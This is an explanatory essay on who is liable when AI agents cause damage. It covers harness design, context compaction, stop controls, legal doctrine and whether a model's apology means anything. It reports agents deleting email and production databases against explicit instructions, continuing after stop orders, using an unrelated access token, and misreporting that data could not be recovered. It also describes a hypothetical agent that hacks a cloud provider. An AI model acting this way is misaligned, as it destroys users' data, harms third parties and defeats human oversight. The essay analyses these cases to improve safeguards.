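# Who Answers When an AI Agent Causes Damage: Liability, Responsibility and the Worth of a Model's Apology

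## Who stands behind an AI agent, and what does it mean to be accountable?

An AI agent is software in which a language model chooses and carries out actions, such as sending email, running commands, deleting files or placing orders, towards a goal someone has set. A chatbot produces text and leaves a person to decide what to do with it, but an agent can act on its own output. People use agents to write software, answer customers, arrange meetings and run errands on the web, often with nobody checking each step.

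AI agents have already wiped mailboxes and company databases and broken into outside systems, and some then produced fluent apologies. But an agent owns nothing, and no court can order it to pay. Anyone who wants the damage put right has to look for a person or organisation behind the software, and there are usually several candidates.

### How an agent works

The language model at the centre of an agent takes in text and produces text. Ordinary software around the model, which engineers often call the harness, does everything else and connects the model to files, websites and accounts. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how the two work together in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness first sends the model a prompt containing standing instructions, a list of available tools, a description of the computer and the user's request. The model returns either a message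 for the user or a request to use a tool, such as a command that lists the files in a folder. If the model requests a tool, the harness runs it, adds the result to the prompt and sends the longer prompt back. This cycle can repeat hundreds of times before the model returns a message with no tool request, and control then returns to the user.

The model writes each command and the harness executes it, so an engineer can build a harness that blocks certain commands or waits for the user's approval, whatever the model has written. The model generates its closing message from the prompt, just as it generates the commands. Whether the message is "I've tidied your inbox" or "I'm sorry, I deleted the wrong folder", nothing in the basic loop checks it against what the commands did.

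A model's context window is the text it can take into account when it produces its next output. The window has a maximum size, and the model's own output counts towards it. Codex sends the whole conversation again with every request, because OpenAI's engineers chose not to rely on a copy stored on the server. The agent's only record of earlier parts of the session is that text. When a session outgrows the window, the harness compacts the record, replacing it with a shorter one. In an early version of Codex, the user triggered compaction by hand and the model wrote a summary; the harness now does it automatically past a set length. Whether an instruction from the first hour still has any effect in the fifth depends partly on what the shorter record keeps.

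Each new session starts with a fresh context window, so vendors give their agents a memory file, a set of stored notes that the harness loads into later sessions. OpenClaw, a personal-assistant agent, has one such file for lasting facts and decisions and another for the user's preferences. Both load when a session starts, but the harness leaves a file out if its records mark the file's origin as untrusted. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, also keeps notes, including the user's corrections, but only the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes load automatically. A memory file gives the model more text to read but does not change the model itself.

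A permission can be real access, such as the password to a mailbox or the list of folders a program may write to, or it can be an instruction in the prompt about when the model should ask first. Codex has both. Its prompt covers when to seek the user's approval, and its commands run in a sandbox, which limits what they can reach. The sandbox covers only Codex's own command-line tool, as Bolin notes, and tools that the user connects from elsewhere need their own safeguards. If a model disregards an instruction to ask before deleting, the deletion goes through unless another control stops it. The deletion would fail, whatever the model writes, if the account had no right to delete.

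### The chain of parties

Suppose Maya, who runs a small letting agency, installs an AI agent, connects it to her work mailbox with full permissions, and tells it to clear out what she no longer needs. It deletes several thousand newsletters and an unread message from Tomas accepting the offer of a flat. The flat goes to someone else, and Tomas pays for three weeks in a hotel.

| Party | In this example | What the party controls |
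|---|---|---|
| Developer | The company that trained the model | How reliably the model follows instructions, and how much testing it had before release |
| Vendor | The company or project that supplies the agent | The harness: which tools the model can use, and whether a deletion waits for a click |
| Hosting company | The mail provider | What a connected program may do in an account, and how long deleted mail stays recoverable |
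| User | Maya | The instruction, the access, and how closely she watches |
| Third party | Tomas | Nothing that matters here |

Other writers identify more parties behind an agent. *Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), lists seven roles, with separate entries for those who make tools and those who run the platforms on which others build agents. It came out of a working group of more than twenty members of the country's legal community, which IMDA convened. One company may fill several roles. OpenAI, for example, is both developer and vendor because it trains models and supplies Codex. But Codex users can change a setting to use another compatible model server, in which case the developer may be a different company.

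Different parties control the model and know how it will be used. The developer can shape the model's general behaviour but has little idea whose mailbox it will end up in, while Maya knows exactly which messages matter but can do almost nothing about how the model behaves. Members of the IMDA group disagreed about what follows from this. Some thought developers should be expected to guard only against general faults, such as invented facts or leaked data, since nobody can anticipate every use. Others thought the party with the most control over the model should carry more of the burden.

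### Four meanings of "responsible"

The question of who is responsible for Tomas's hotel bill can mean at least four things, and much of the confusion about AI agents comes from mixing them up.

It can be a question about causes. The agent's delete command caused the loss, and so did Maya's vague instruction and the vendor's choice to allow deletions without confirmation. Something can cause harm without having a mind or behaving badly, as a burst pipe does.

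Accountability can mean moral blame, which fits someone who knew or should have known better and could have acted differently. Maya deserves some blame if she clicked past a clear warning. The vendor's managers deserve more if they saw the fault in testing and released the product anyway. Some philosophers argue that no one can fairly be blamed for certain harms caused by machines, a situation known as the responsibility gap.

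Answerability means owing someone an explanation. Maya owes Tomas an account of what happened to his message, even if she took every sensible precaution, because she gave the agent access to the mailbox he was writing to. Regulators use a formal version of this idea. The Hong Kong Monetary Authority expects bank boards to remain accountable for all decisions that AI makes on the bank's behalf. The Solicitors Journal, which reports this, warns against confusing such accountability with liability. A board may have to explain itself to the regulator while it is still unsettled who must compensate the customer.

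Legal liability means owing compensation or a penalty that a court or authority can enforce. Only an entity with legal personality can be liable, meaning one that can own property, owe duties, sue and be sued. People and companies have legal personality, but AI agents do not. The Law Commission's *AI and the Law* (2025), a discussion paper from the body that reviews the law of England and Wales, concludes that no one can sue or prosecute an AI system, so a claimant must find a person or company to hold accountable. The US law firm Frankfurt Kurnit expects American courts to take the same view and notes that an agent can neither pay damages nor appear in court.

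Liability and blame often don't coincide. A manufacturer may owe compensation for a defect that no reasonable person would blame it for, and a reckless user may owe nothing because they happened to cause no damage. Being accountable means being answerable, liable or both, so that someone else is entitled to demand an explanation, a repair or a payment.

### The forms of liability

When two parties have a contract, as Maya and the vendor probably do, its terms usually determine who bears a loss. Tomas has no contract with the vendor or the developer and generally cannot enforce their contracts with others, so he has to rely on tort law, which covers civil wrongs that don't depend on a contract.

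Negligence is liability for harm caused by a failure to take reasonable care. The injured person normally has to show that the other party owed them a duty of care, fell short of it and so caused a foreseeable kind of harm.

Strict liability applies whether or not the defendant took care. Courts and legislatures have mostly reserved it for dangerous activities and defective goods. In the classic English case *Rylands v Fletcher*, a reservoir burst and flooded a neighbour's mine.

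Under product liability law, those who make or supply a defective product are liable for the harm the defect causes. Whether an agent counts as a product depends on the country. In *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?*, the lawyer Tom Whittaker says that the United Kingdom's Consumer Protection Act 1987 probably does not cover pure software. A European Union directive, however, expressly covers software that reaches the market after 9 December 2026.

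Vicarious liability makes one person, typically an employer, pay for a wrong that another person committed. An AI agent is not a person in English law, so no one can be vicariously liable for what it does, but an employer can still be liable for an employee who used it wrongly.

In law, "agent" has long meant a person with authority to act for someone else, such as an estate agent who signs on a seller's behalf. An AI agent is not an agent in this legal sense, although courts may apply some of the same rules when they decide whether its actions bind the user.

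### How an accountability gap arises

An accountability gap exists when an AI agent has caused harm and the victim cannot make anyone explain it, repair it or pay for it. This is broader than what the Law Commission calls a "liability gap", in which no person or company is legally liable, because a victim with a valid claim may still get nothing from it.

An AI agent might cause damage without anyone being at fault. The IMDA group worked through an invented case. Alice has told her assistant agent to check with her before any high-impact step. She asks it to book a class that opens for booking at midnight. The document with her details is unavailable because the cloud provider is doing maintenance, so the agent hacks into the provider's servers to fetch it. The break-in prolongs the outage and exposes other customers' documents, and some of those customers lose money to identity thieves.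 The agent's written reasoning includes the point that it ought to consult Alice, then that she is asleep and the class may fill up. The group accepted that every party might have taken reasonable care.

Some members answered that everyone now knows agents do unexpected things, so anyone who builds or uses one has arguably foreseen the unexpected. The Law Commission makes much the same observation but adds that a defendant who took all reasonable precautions has not been negligent, even when harm is foreseeable. The argument therefore only removes the excuse that nobody could have seen the harm coming. It is unclear how often real defendants will have taken all reasonable precautions, since such care is much easier to stipulate in a hypothetical than to find in practice.

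Probably more often, someone was careless but the victim cannot prove it. Several companies contributed to the agent's behaviour, and it may be impossible to tell whether the model's training, the vendor's code or the user's wording caused the damage. Interface's *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025), a policy brief on AI agents, calls this the problem of "many hands" and adds that victims do not always know that an agent was involved. Expert evidence is expensive, and the relevant records may be trade secrets.

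Lawyers disagree about how serious this is. In July 2026 Lavy, Munden and colleagues published *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, a non-binding statement for the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an industry-led group, on how existing English law applies to unintended harm. According to Whittaker's summary, they see no special difficulty, in general, in applying the usual test of causation, and think judges can deal with the hard cases. But the Law Gazette reported that they also accept that gaps may emerge in proving causation when autonomous systems make the decisions. The Singapore group was also divided, with some members thinking the problems of proof were familiar and others thinking they were far greater than usual. The doctrine may hardly matter to someone in Tomas's position, because an expert's report on a language model could easily cost more than three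 weeks in a hotel.

The loss may also be of a kind the law does not compensate. Tomas's is a pure economic loss, meaning that it did not result from injury to a person or damage to property, and tort law is much less ready to make strangers pay for such losses. Interface gives the example of earnings someone loses because an agent made them miss a job opportunity, and says that compensation for many rights violations is similarly difficult to get. Such gaps existed long before AI. The law deliberately leaves many harms without a remedy, as the Law Commission points out, so a gap does not show that anyone ought to close it.

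A victim can also win and still collect nothing. The person legally at fault may be an individual user who is the easiest defendant to identify but has few savings and no insurance. Legal uncertainty can make suitable insurance harder to get, and without it the victim may go without help or depend on public money. The IMDA group also expected companies with more bargaining power to disclaim what liability they can, leaving consumers with most of the risk.

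## What happened when agents deleted data and ignored orders to stop?

Maya's mailbox is an invented example, but something similar happened in February 2026 to Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, whose field is getting AI systems to do what people intend. In two other well-documented cases, agents deleted data on the coding platform Replit in July 2025 and at the software company PocketOS in April 2026. All three users published what their agents wrote afterwards. Most of what is known about these incidents comes from those users, although Replit and PocketOS's hosting company each confirmed important parts of their accounts.

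### Summer Yue's inbox

Yue ran OpenClaw on a Mac mini desktop computer and could message it from her phone. It had worked well on a "toy" inbox for weeks, so she gave it her real one. The programmer Willison (2026) reproduced her posts about what followed. She had asked the agent to suggest what it would archive or delete, and told it "don't action until I tell you to".

The agent started deleting anyway. Yue's screenshots show it running one command after another against the inbox, with comments such as "Nuclear option: trash EVERYTHING in inbox older than Feb 15". At 6:00 pm she asked what was going on. She wrote "Do not do that" at 6:01, "Stop don't do anything" at 6:02 and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03. The agent kept running commands, one of them with a note to keep looping until everything old was gone. Yue ran to the Mac mini, "like I was defusing a bomb", and killed all the processes on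 it.

She then asked the agent whether it remembered that it was not to act without her approval. The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission* quotes the reply, which began, "Yes, I remember. And I violated it." The agent wrote that it had trashed and archived hundreds of emails without showing her a plan, and that it had saved a new hard rule to its memory requiring it to show the plan and get approval before acting. It ended with "I'm sorry. It won't happen again." Yue's question had just restated the rule, so the model could have produced "I remember" even if it had retained nothing of her original order.

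Published accounts disagree on how many emails Yue lost. The figure of "hundreds" comes from the agent. Çıtak (2026), in *Meta head Summer Yue loses 200+ emails to rogue OpenClaw agent*, puts it at over 200, while Goldman (2026), in *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great*, and Gizmodo's *Meta Exec Learns the Hard Way* both report that the agent deleted her entire inbox. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) describes only an attempt to delete emails. Archiving only moves a message out of the inbox, and mail services usually keep trashed messages for some weeks, so Yue may have lost very little permanently.

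The cause is also less certain than most of the coverage suggests. Yue said that her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, and that her instruction was lost in the process. This is plausible, but it is one user's reading of what happened on her own machine. Another user suggested that the agent might have had instructions to be proactive. In a post that appears in Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, Yue replied that she had already deleted all of those she could find, but that she might have missed something and had not figured that part out yet.

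Yue called the incident a "rookie mistake", but the vendor deserved some of the blame. The first line of OpenClaw's website promised that the product "Clears your inbox" (Ahmed, 2026, *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'*), although its creator, Peter Steinberger, had also acknowledged that the tool was unfinished. The researcher Kate Crawford raised the case a few days later at the Mobile World Congress in Barcelona. When companies answer complaints with "the algorithm did it", she calls it accountability laundering.

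### Jason Lemkin's code freeze

Replit is a platform where people describe the software they want and an agent writes the code. Jason Lemkin, a technology entrepreneur, tried it in July 2025 and posted about it daily. By the eighth day, before the deletion, he was already complaining of "rogue changes, lies, code overwrites, and making up fake data", according to Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze*.

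Lemkin had declared a "code and action freeze" and explicitly directed the agent to make no more changes without permission. On the ninth day he found that it had deleted the live database, which by the agent's count held records on 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies. When questioned, the agent wrote a long admission that it had run commands without permission and had "panicked instead of thinking" when some queries came back empty. It called this "a catastrophic failure on my part". When Lemkin had it score its behaviour on a scale of data catastrophes, it gave itself 95 out of 100.

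The agent also told Lemkin, wrongly, that a rollback, which returns a database to an earlier state, would not work. Fortune reported that he recovered the data by hand and could not tell whether the agent had made the answer up or lacked information about the recovery options. A user who believed the agent might have given up on recoverable data.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that the agent had deleted data from the production (live) database and called this "unacceptable". Lemkin is therefore not the only source for the deletion, although the record counts and the agent's statements come from the conversations he posted. Masad announced that Replit was starting to separate development and production databases automatically, improving its rollback system, and working on a mode in which users could plan with the agent without risking their code. Those fixes suggest that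 the freeze had been only a text instruction that the model was supposed to follow. Lemkin welcomed them, and later told Fortune that next time he would challenge what the agent told him about the damage.

### PocketOS and the nine-second deletion

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use to manage bookings, payments and vehicles. On Friday 24 April 2026, Cursor, a coding agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was working on a routine task for the company's founder. Crane gives the founder's own account in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

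The agent was working in the staging environment, a test copy of the system, when it ran into a problem with login credentials. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume, a unit of storage at PocketOS's hosting company, Railway, though nobody had told it to delete anything. To do this it needed an access token, a string of characters that works like a password for programs, and it found one in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created the token for adding and removing web domains and did not know it could also delete storage. The agent sent Railway a single command, which deleted the production database and the backups on the same volume. The deletion took nine seconds, and Railway's system required no confirmation.

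When Crane asked why, the agent's reply began with "NEVER FUCKING GUESS!", apparently a line from its instructions, followed by "that's exactly what I did". The agent wrote that it had assumed the deletion would affect only the test copy, and that it had neither checked this nor read Railway's documentation. The reply, which Crane called a confession, also included the sentence "I violated every principle I was given" and quoted a standing rule against destructive commands that the user has not requested.

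On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect hire cars from firms that no longer had records of their bookings. Crane restored a three-month-old backup and spent the day helping his customers rebuild the rest from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. More than thirty hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell him whether it could recover the data.

On 27 April Crane posted that Railway had recovered the data, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026). Writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab says that the customer has all its data back. He explains that Railway keeps off-site disaster backups whether or not a customer sets up its own, and that the deletion had made the customer's backups look unavailable. Some accounts still describe a lasting loss. *AI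 coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* (Jacobs, 2026) treats the three months of records as permanently gone, and the AI-generated summary in the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) refers to "significant data loss". Both probably rely on Crane's first post. Crane had been bitterly critical of Railway, so his statement that the data came back is good evidence, although the claim that nothing was missing comes from Railway.

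Railway also confirmed that the agent had found the token on the user's machine, and that a deletion sent by this route took effect immediately, with no way to undo it. Crane wrote that every Railway token carried full powers, but according to Abdelwahab, Railway did offer narrower ones, though the process for creating a token didn't make the choice obvious. Crane is the only source for the text of the confession and the rules in force that day. He had contacted lawyers by the time he published his account. Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic.

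### How compaction loses an instruction

At the start of Yue's session, the record that OpenClaw sent to the model would have contained her request and her order to wait. Each search of her large inbox then added a great deal of text, and OpenClaw had to shorten the record as it approached the limit of the context window. OpenClaw's *Compaction* (2026), documentation from shortly before the incident, describes how the harness summarises the older part of the conversation and keeps the recent messages intact. An order from the start of the session falls in the older part. If the summary mentioned clearing out the inbox but left out the order to wait, the model's next input would have described a half-finished clean-up with no mention of approval.

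OpenClaw keeps the full conversation on disk, but the model receives only the summary. Agents compact the conversation earlier than the context window requires because models tend to perform worse on very long inputs, a problem that *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) calls context rot.

According to the current version of OpenClaw's *Compaction*, the model that writes the summary receives at most 160,000 characters of conversation. If the history is longer, the newest messages get half of that space and the user's own older messages get a quarter, because those carry the requests, decisions and corrections. By default, the harness then checks the summary for missing requests and asks for a new one if it finds any. After a set number of attempts, it accepts the best summary it has so that the session can continue, and pending requests may be lost. Before compacting, OpenClaw also reminds the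 agent to save important notes to its memory files, but this helps only if the model treats the user's restriction as important.

Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, ran seven models through 1,323 test episodes in which the context contained a rule about what the agent could do. The models never broke the rule while it was visible. After the context was compacted into a summary, they broke it in 30% of episodes, and in 59% in the worst case. They still never broke it when the summary kept the rule, but they did in 38% of episodes when the summary left it out. If these averages cover the same episodes, the summaries lost the rule about four times out of five.

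These results make Yue's diagnosis more credible, but they also show that it is incomplete. In 62% of the episodes where the rule had disappeared, the agent still did not break it. Losing the order to wait would explain why OpenClaw had no instruction stopping it, but not why it moved from suggesting deletions to carrying them out. That may be why Yue was still wondering about the instructions to be proactive.

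Chen also found that the effect was 8.3 times larger for an organisation's own policies than for hard safety norms. Presumably models learn the general norms in training, but an order like "Ask me before you delete" exists only in the conversation. *Lost in Context Compaction* (2026) calls this kind of order a side constraint, since it governs how the agent should do a task and continues to apply as the work goes on. One of its examples is nearly the same as Yue's case. A user asks for deletion suggestions and tells the agent not to act yet, but after compaction the agent deletes ten emails.

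A vendor could easily miss the problem in testing. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) reports that agents' scores on standard tasks barely changed when they were forced to compact after between 160,000 and 380,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). But in records of real coding sessions, compaction dropped instructions about how to work and what to leave alone six times more often than descriptions of what to build. Standard tasks mostly test whether the agent builds the right thing, so an agent can score well on them and still forget what it must not touch. Losses also became more frequent with repeated compaction.

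One remedy, which Chen calls constraint pinning, is to keep such rules out of the summary and carry them over separately. It brought violations back to zero and added about 47 tokens, though Chen also reports cases where it fails. Because it adds so few tokens, a vendor would need a good reason to leave it out.

But pinning only ensures that the model still receives the rule. *SEQUOR* (2026), a test built on simulated conversations, found that models get worse at following instructions as conversations grow longer, even when there is only one constraint. At PocketOS, the agent deleted the database even though its standing instructions, which a harness normally includes in every request, prohibited destructive commands, and nobody blamed compaction for the deletion.

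### What happens to a message sent in the middle of a task

Compaction might explain why OpenClaw started deleting, but it doesn't explain why the later messages Yue sent from her phone had no effect, because those were new and hadn't been summarized.

The harness received the order to stop before the model did and compared it with a short list of stop words. OpenClaw's code change *fix(auto-reply): expand standalone stop phrases* shows that until late February 2026, a user could end a run by sending the command "/stop" or one of six words: stop, esc, abort, wait, exit or interrupt. The word had to be the entire message, so the harness treated "Do not do that", "Stop don't do anything" and "STOP OPENCLAW" as ordinary conversation. A plain "stop" should have worked, and Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director* reports that other users told Yue so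 afterwards. But a frightened person naturally types something longer and more emphatic.

The release notes for OpenClaw (2026) version 2026.2.24, which followed within days of Yue's post, list many more stop phrases, including "stop openclaw" and "do not do that". The code change adds "stop don't do anything". All three of Yue's orders would now end a run. Neither document mentions her, but the close match is unlikely to be a coincidence. The harness still compares whole messages, however, so "stop deleting my email", which is not among the phrases in OpenClaw's *Chat commands, aborting tasks, and stopping a run*, would go to the model like any other message.

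According to OpenClaw's *Command Queue* (2026), the default setting in January 2026 held any message not on the list until the current run ended, then delivered the held messages together. If Yue had not changed that setting, the model may not have received any of her orders while it was deleting, in which case it did not ignore them. This would fit the screenshots, but it is an inference from the documentation and nobody has confirmed it.

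OpenClaw now tries to deliver messages during the run, but an ordinary message does not interrupt a command that is already running, according to OpenClaw's *Steering queue*. If the model has requested several commands in sequence, the harness can skip those that have not started, but commands running in parallel all finish first. A script that deletes emails in a loop counts as one command, so an order to stop might not reach the model until the mailbox is empty. The same documentation warns that asking the agent to stop in ordinary language does not confirm that anything has stopped.

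Once the message reaches the model, it is more text in the prompt, alongside the original task and the results so far. Training makes a model likely to obey it but doesn't guarantee obedience. A developer can write the duty to stop into the system prompt, the standing instructions that rank above anything the user types, but *The Law of Stop* (2026) points out that this is "only another consideration the model weighs". Crane cites an incident from December 2025 in which a Cursor user typed "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING". By his account, the agent acknowledged the order and then ran more commands, and a member of Cursor's team publicly admitted to a critical bug.

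More systematic evidence comes from *When Users Change Their Mind* (2026), which tested six models on web tasks in which a simulated user added to, revised or partly withdrew the request midway. Even capable agents often kept acting on assumptions that the new message had made outdated. These results may not fully apply to emergency stops, because a change of mind is a gentler interruption. Tests of emergency stops also have to check what the agent does, not just what it writes. *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?* (2026) counts an agent as stopped only if it issues no further commands after the halt, and separately records whether its final message mentions the halt.

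Even a recognised stop phrase may not stop everything. Commands that OpenClaw has started in the background need a separate kill instruction, which the documentation tells users to ask the agent to issue. Stopping a run from the chat also leaves the main OpenClaw program running on the computer. That program has its own stop command, which users often confuse with the one in the chat, according to the how-to site All Things How.

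### Stop instructions and stop controls

A stop instruction is a message telling the agent to stop, while a stop control ends the process or removes its access, regardless of what the model writes next. Yue sent three stop instructions, then crossed the room to use a stop control. *The Law of Stop* notes that the harness is conventional software, so cutting a connection or closing an account will halt it.

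| Measure | What carries it out | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| An order in ordinary words | The model | It may arrive late, and the model may not follow it |
| A recognised stop phrase | The harness | The wording must match, and background commands may continue |
| Killing the process | The computer's operating system | Someone needs access to the machine |
| Revoking a password or token | The service that issued it | The agent may hold or find another |
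| Approval before each command | The harness, on the machine that runs the command | The user may switch it off or click without reading |
| Delayed deletion | The hosting company | Customers may lose the use of their data until someone restores it |

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends that developers build shutdown and override mechanisms outside the agent's reasoning loop, where the agent cannot tamper with them. It also recommends ways to pause or redirect an agent without ending the job. This matters because people hesitate to use a control that throws away hours of work.

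All of these measures except approval and delayed deletion rely on a person noticing in time. Yue was watching and still needed at least three minutes. The deletion at PocketOS took nine seconds, which was too fast for anyone to intervene. *The Law of Stop* adds that a system can distort the evidence a person would use to decide whether to stop it. Replit's agent gave Lemkin false information about recovery, and an agent could also misreport work still in progress.

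OpenClaw has had a feature that can require the user's approval before a command runs. According to a copy of its documentation, the machine that runs the command enforces the approval rule, and if the harness needs to ask the user but can't show the question, the command is refused by default. OpenClaw's *Slash commands* lists settings that range from never asking to asking every time, as well as a mode that skips approvals altogether. Yue's screenshots label the deletions as "Exec" commands, which this feature covers. If she had set it to ask every time, the first deletion would have waited for her answer, and compaction could not have removed her rule because it would have been stored in a settings file on the Mac mini.

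This leaves open whether Yue or the vendor should have made that choice. An agent that asks before every command is tedious to use, and a user who has approved two hundred harmless searches will probably approve the next command without reading it. A vendor can reduce the problem by having the agent ask only before commands that are hard to reverse. Crane, who describes system prompts as "advisory, not enforcing", wants destructive operations to require a confirmation that an agent cannot complete by itself, such as a text message to the account holder.

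Hosting companies can also make mistakes easier to undo. Before the PocketOS incident, a customer who deleted a volume through Railway's website had 48 hours to reverse the decision. There was no such delay when a program sent the command directly, which was the route agents were most likely to use. Railway now applies the delay to both routes.

The Singapore Consensus expects whoever controls the environment in which an agent runs to halt the agent and, where necessary, reverse its effects. At PocketOS that was largely Railway, the only party able to restore the database. Yue owned the Mac mini in her case, but her mail provider determined how long the messages in the trash stayed recoverable.

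## What does an apology require, and can a model supply it?

The OpenClaw agent's message to Summer Yue ended with "I'm sorry. It won't happen again." People usually say these two sentences together, but philosophers of language treat them as different acts, and a speaker can perform either one alone.

### Apologising and promising

People often do things by speaking. Someone who says "I promise", for example, has promised. The philosopher J. L. Austin, in *How to Do Things with Words*, sorted acts of this kind into five classes. Promises are commissives, whose purpose is to commit the speaker to a course of action. Apologies are behabitives, which are reactions to what people have done or what has happened to them. Behabitives also commit the speaker, but only by implication. Someone who blames a friend for lying has not promised never to lie, but it would be odd for them to lie immediately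 afterwards. Austin added that behabitives are especially open to insincerity.

John Searle, in *A Taxonomy of Illocutionary Acts*, thought Austin's classes of speech acts overlapped too much and looked for clearer principles for sorting them. One is the state of mind that an act expresses. An apology expresses regret for something the speaker did, while a promise expresses an intention and places the speaker under an obligation. Another is whether the words are supposed to match the world or the world is supposed to be changed to match the words. Searle borrowed an example from Elizabeth Anscombe, in which a man shops from a list while a detective writes down everything he takes. If the detective has written "bacon" and the man bought pork chops, the detective can fix the mistake by correcting his list, but the shopper can't fix his by crossing out "bacon" on his own.

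"It won't happen again" could be a promise or a prediction. A promise is like the shopper's list, which the shopper is supposed to follow, while a prediction is like the detective's, which is supposed to match what the shopper does. If the sentence was a prediction and the agent deletes more emails next week, its only fault is that it was false. If it was a promise, someone has broken an obligation, and Yue would want to know who.

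On Searle's account, an insincere apology still expresses regret, even though the speaker has none. So even if a language model has no regret, that alone doesn't show that it can't apologise.

### What an apology does for the person wronged

Jeffrey Helmreich's *The Apologetic Stance* (2015) argues against the idea that apologies work by conveying information. In its example, Jack has given away a secret of Jill's, and she questions him. He admits that he told and that it was wrong, and says that he regrets it for that reason and won't do it again. Jill now has all the facts an apology would normally give her, yet Jack has not apologised. Yue's, Lemkin's and Crane's agents confessed in much the same way, in answer to a user's questions.

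Helmreich thinks Jack leaves out a change in how he treats Jill. Someone who wrongs a person and then carries on as before is treating her as someone it was acceptable to wrong. Paying for the damage doesn't end this by itself, since he would also pay if he could buy permission to wrong her. In an apology, the wrongdoer offers whatever repair he can, admits that it falls short, and asks the victim to accept it anyway. The apology also gives her a right to hold him to that attitude. If he later behaves as though nothing had happened, she can object that he apologised. Yue could make the same objection to her agent, but the model would probably respond with another apology.

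Helmreich denies that an apology is essentially a pledge to behave better, because people apologise on their deathbeds, when they have no future conduct to pledge. But he expects a sincere apologiser to be disposed not to repeat the wrong. That disposition matters especially to a user who will connect the same agent to the same mailbox tomorrow.

Pamela Hieronymi argues in *Articulating an Uncompromising Forgiveness* (2001) that a past wrong that nothing has marked as wrong still implies that it is acceptable to treat the victim this way. The victim's resentment is a protest against that claim. Once the offender has disowned the act by apologizing and the victim has accepted the apology, she has nothing left to protest. She has to believe that he does not now intend to do it again, but she doesn't have to trust him in future.

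A claim of this kind needs someone to make it, which is why, as Hieronymi says, people don't resent accidents. If the deletion of Tomas's message was an accident, like a burst pipe, the agent has nothing to withdraw. But a vendor that sells an agent able to empty a mailbox without asking has made a decision about how much other people's messages matter. So has a user who gives the agent full permissions and doesn't supervise it. Hieronymi does not discuss machines, but her account suggests that an apology from the vendor or the user would do more for Tomas than one from the agent.

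The most demanding standard comes from Nick Smith (2017), in *Apologies as Remedies, Apologies as Weapons*. His "categorical apology" has thirteen elements, including a detailed factual record that both sides accept, a separate admission of each harm, redress, lifelong reform, and appropriate sorrow and guilt. The separate admissions matter because people often apologise for the wrong thing. Smith cites a bishop who faced charges of sexual assault and apparently apologised for breaking his vow of chastity. The list is an ideal to measure apologies against, and few real ones come close. Victims may care a great deal about some elements and very little about others.

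The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a growing consensus on a shorter list: acknowledging that the act happened and was inappropriate, recognising responsibility, expressing regret, and declaring an intention not to do it again. This list omits repair, which Smith requires. According to Wringe (2024), in *Who Are “We” to Apologize?*, Andrew Cohen goes further and defines an apology as an offer to repair a wrong. Including repair, five conditions cover most of what these writers require: a true account of the wrong, acceptance of blame, regret, repair, and forbearance (a commitment not to repeat the wrong).

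### The conditions applied to a model, a company and a user

Suppose that the model, the vendor and Maya each send Tomas an apology for the lost message.

| Condition | Model | Company | User |
|---|---|---|---|
| True account | Possible, but unreliable | Yes, if it investigates and publishes | Partly |
| Acceptance of blame | In words only | Yes, for its own decisions | Yes, for her instruction and the access she gave |
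| Regret | Unknown, and the words are poor evidence | Not felt, except by its people | Yes |
| Repair | Only what its access allows | Yes | Yes, within her means |
| Forbearance | Can state it but not guarantee it | Yes | Yes |

While the session's record is in the context window, the model's input contains the exact commands that did the damage, which is more than most people have when they explain themselves. But its account may not match the record, as Lemkin found when Replit's agent wrongly told him that a rollback wouldn't work. A company has logs and staff to read them, but it also has a motive to be vague, and Smith warns against phrases like "unacceptable things happened". Maya can say what she asked for and what she allowed, but probably not why the agent picked out Tomas's message.

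Smith argues that accepting blame requires standing, meaning that the apologiser must be the one responsible. A model can easily write that everything was its fault, but this does not determine who has to answer to Tomas, and it may draw attention away from the people who do. Smith describes how individuals sometimes let an organisation take blame that is theirs, and a company could let its software take the blame in the same way. Replit's agent called the deletion "a catastrophic failure on my part", which left out everyone who had allowed it to write to a live database.

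An agent might be able to repair some of the damage, such as by recovering a message from the trash if it still has access to the mailbox, but it can't pay for three weeks in a hotel. Wringe asks what kind of offer an apology is if the speaker can't fulfil it, and the model is in that position for most of what Tomas lost. The vendor and Maya can both pay, and the vendor can usually pay more.

Forbearance requires some control over what happens later. Maya can remove the agent's permission to delete, and the vendor can change the product for everyone. The model can only write that it will behave differently, and whether it does depends on what later sessions load.

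The remaining requirement is regret, which Maya and the vendor's employees can feel. Whether a language model feels anything is an open question, but its apologies are weak evidence either way, because its training would probably produce them even if it felt nothing.

### Where the words come from

A developer first trains a language model to predict the next piece of text in a very large body of human writing. People in that writing often say sorry when they receive a complaint, so the model learns that an apology is likely to follow one. The developer then has people rate or compare the model's replies, and adjusts the model to produce more of the kinds they prefer. A second model, trained to predict those ratings, often does much of the scoring. A rater reading an angry message will probably prefer a reply that admits the fault to one that argues about it. A developer can add training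 that rewards accurate admissions, but neither of these basic stages requires the model to have done what it apologises for.

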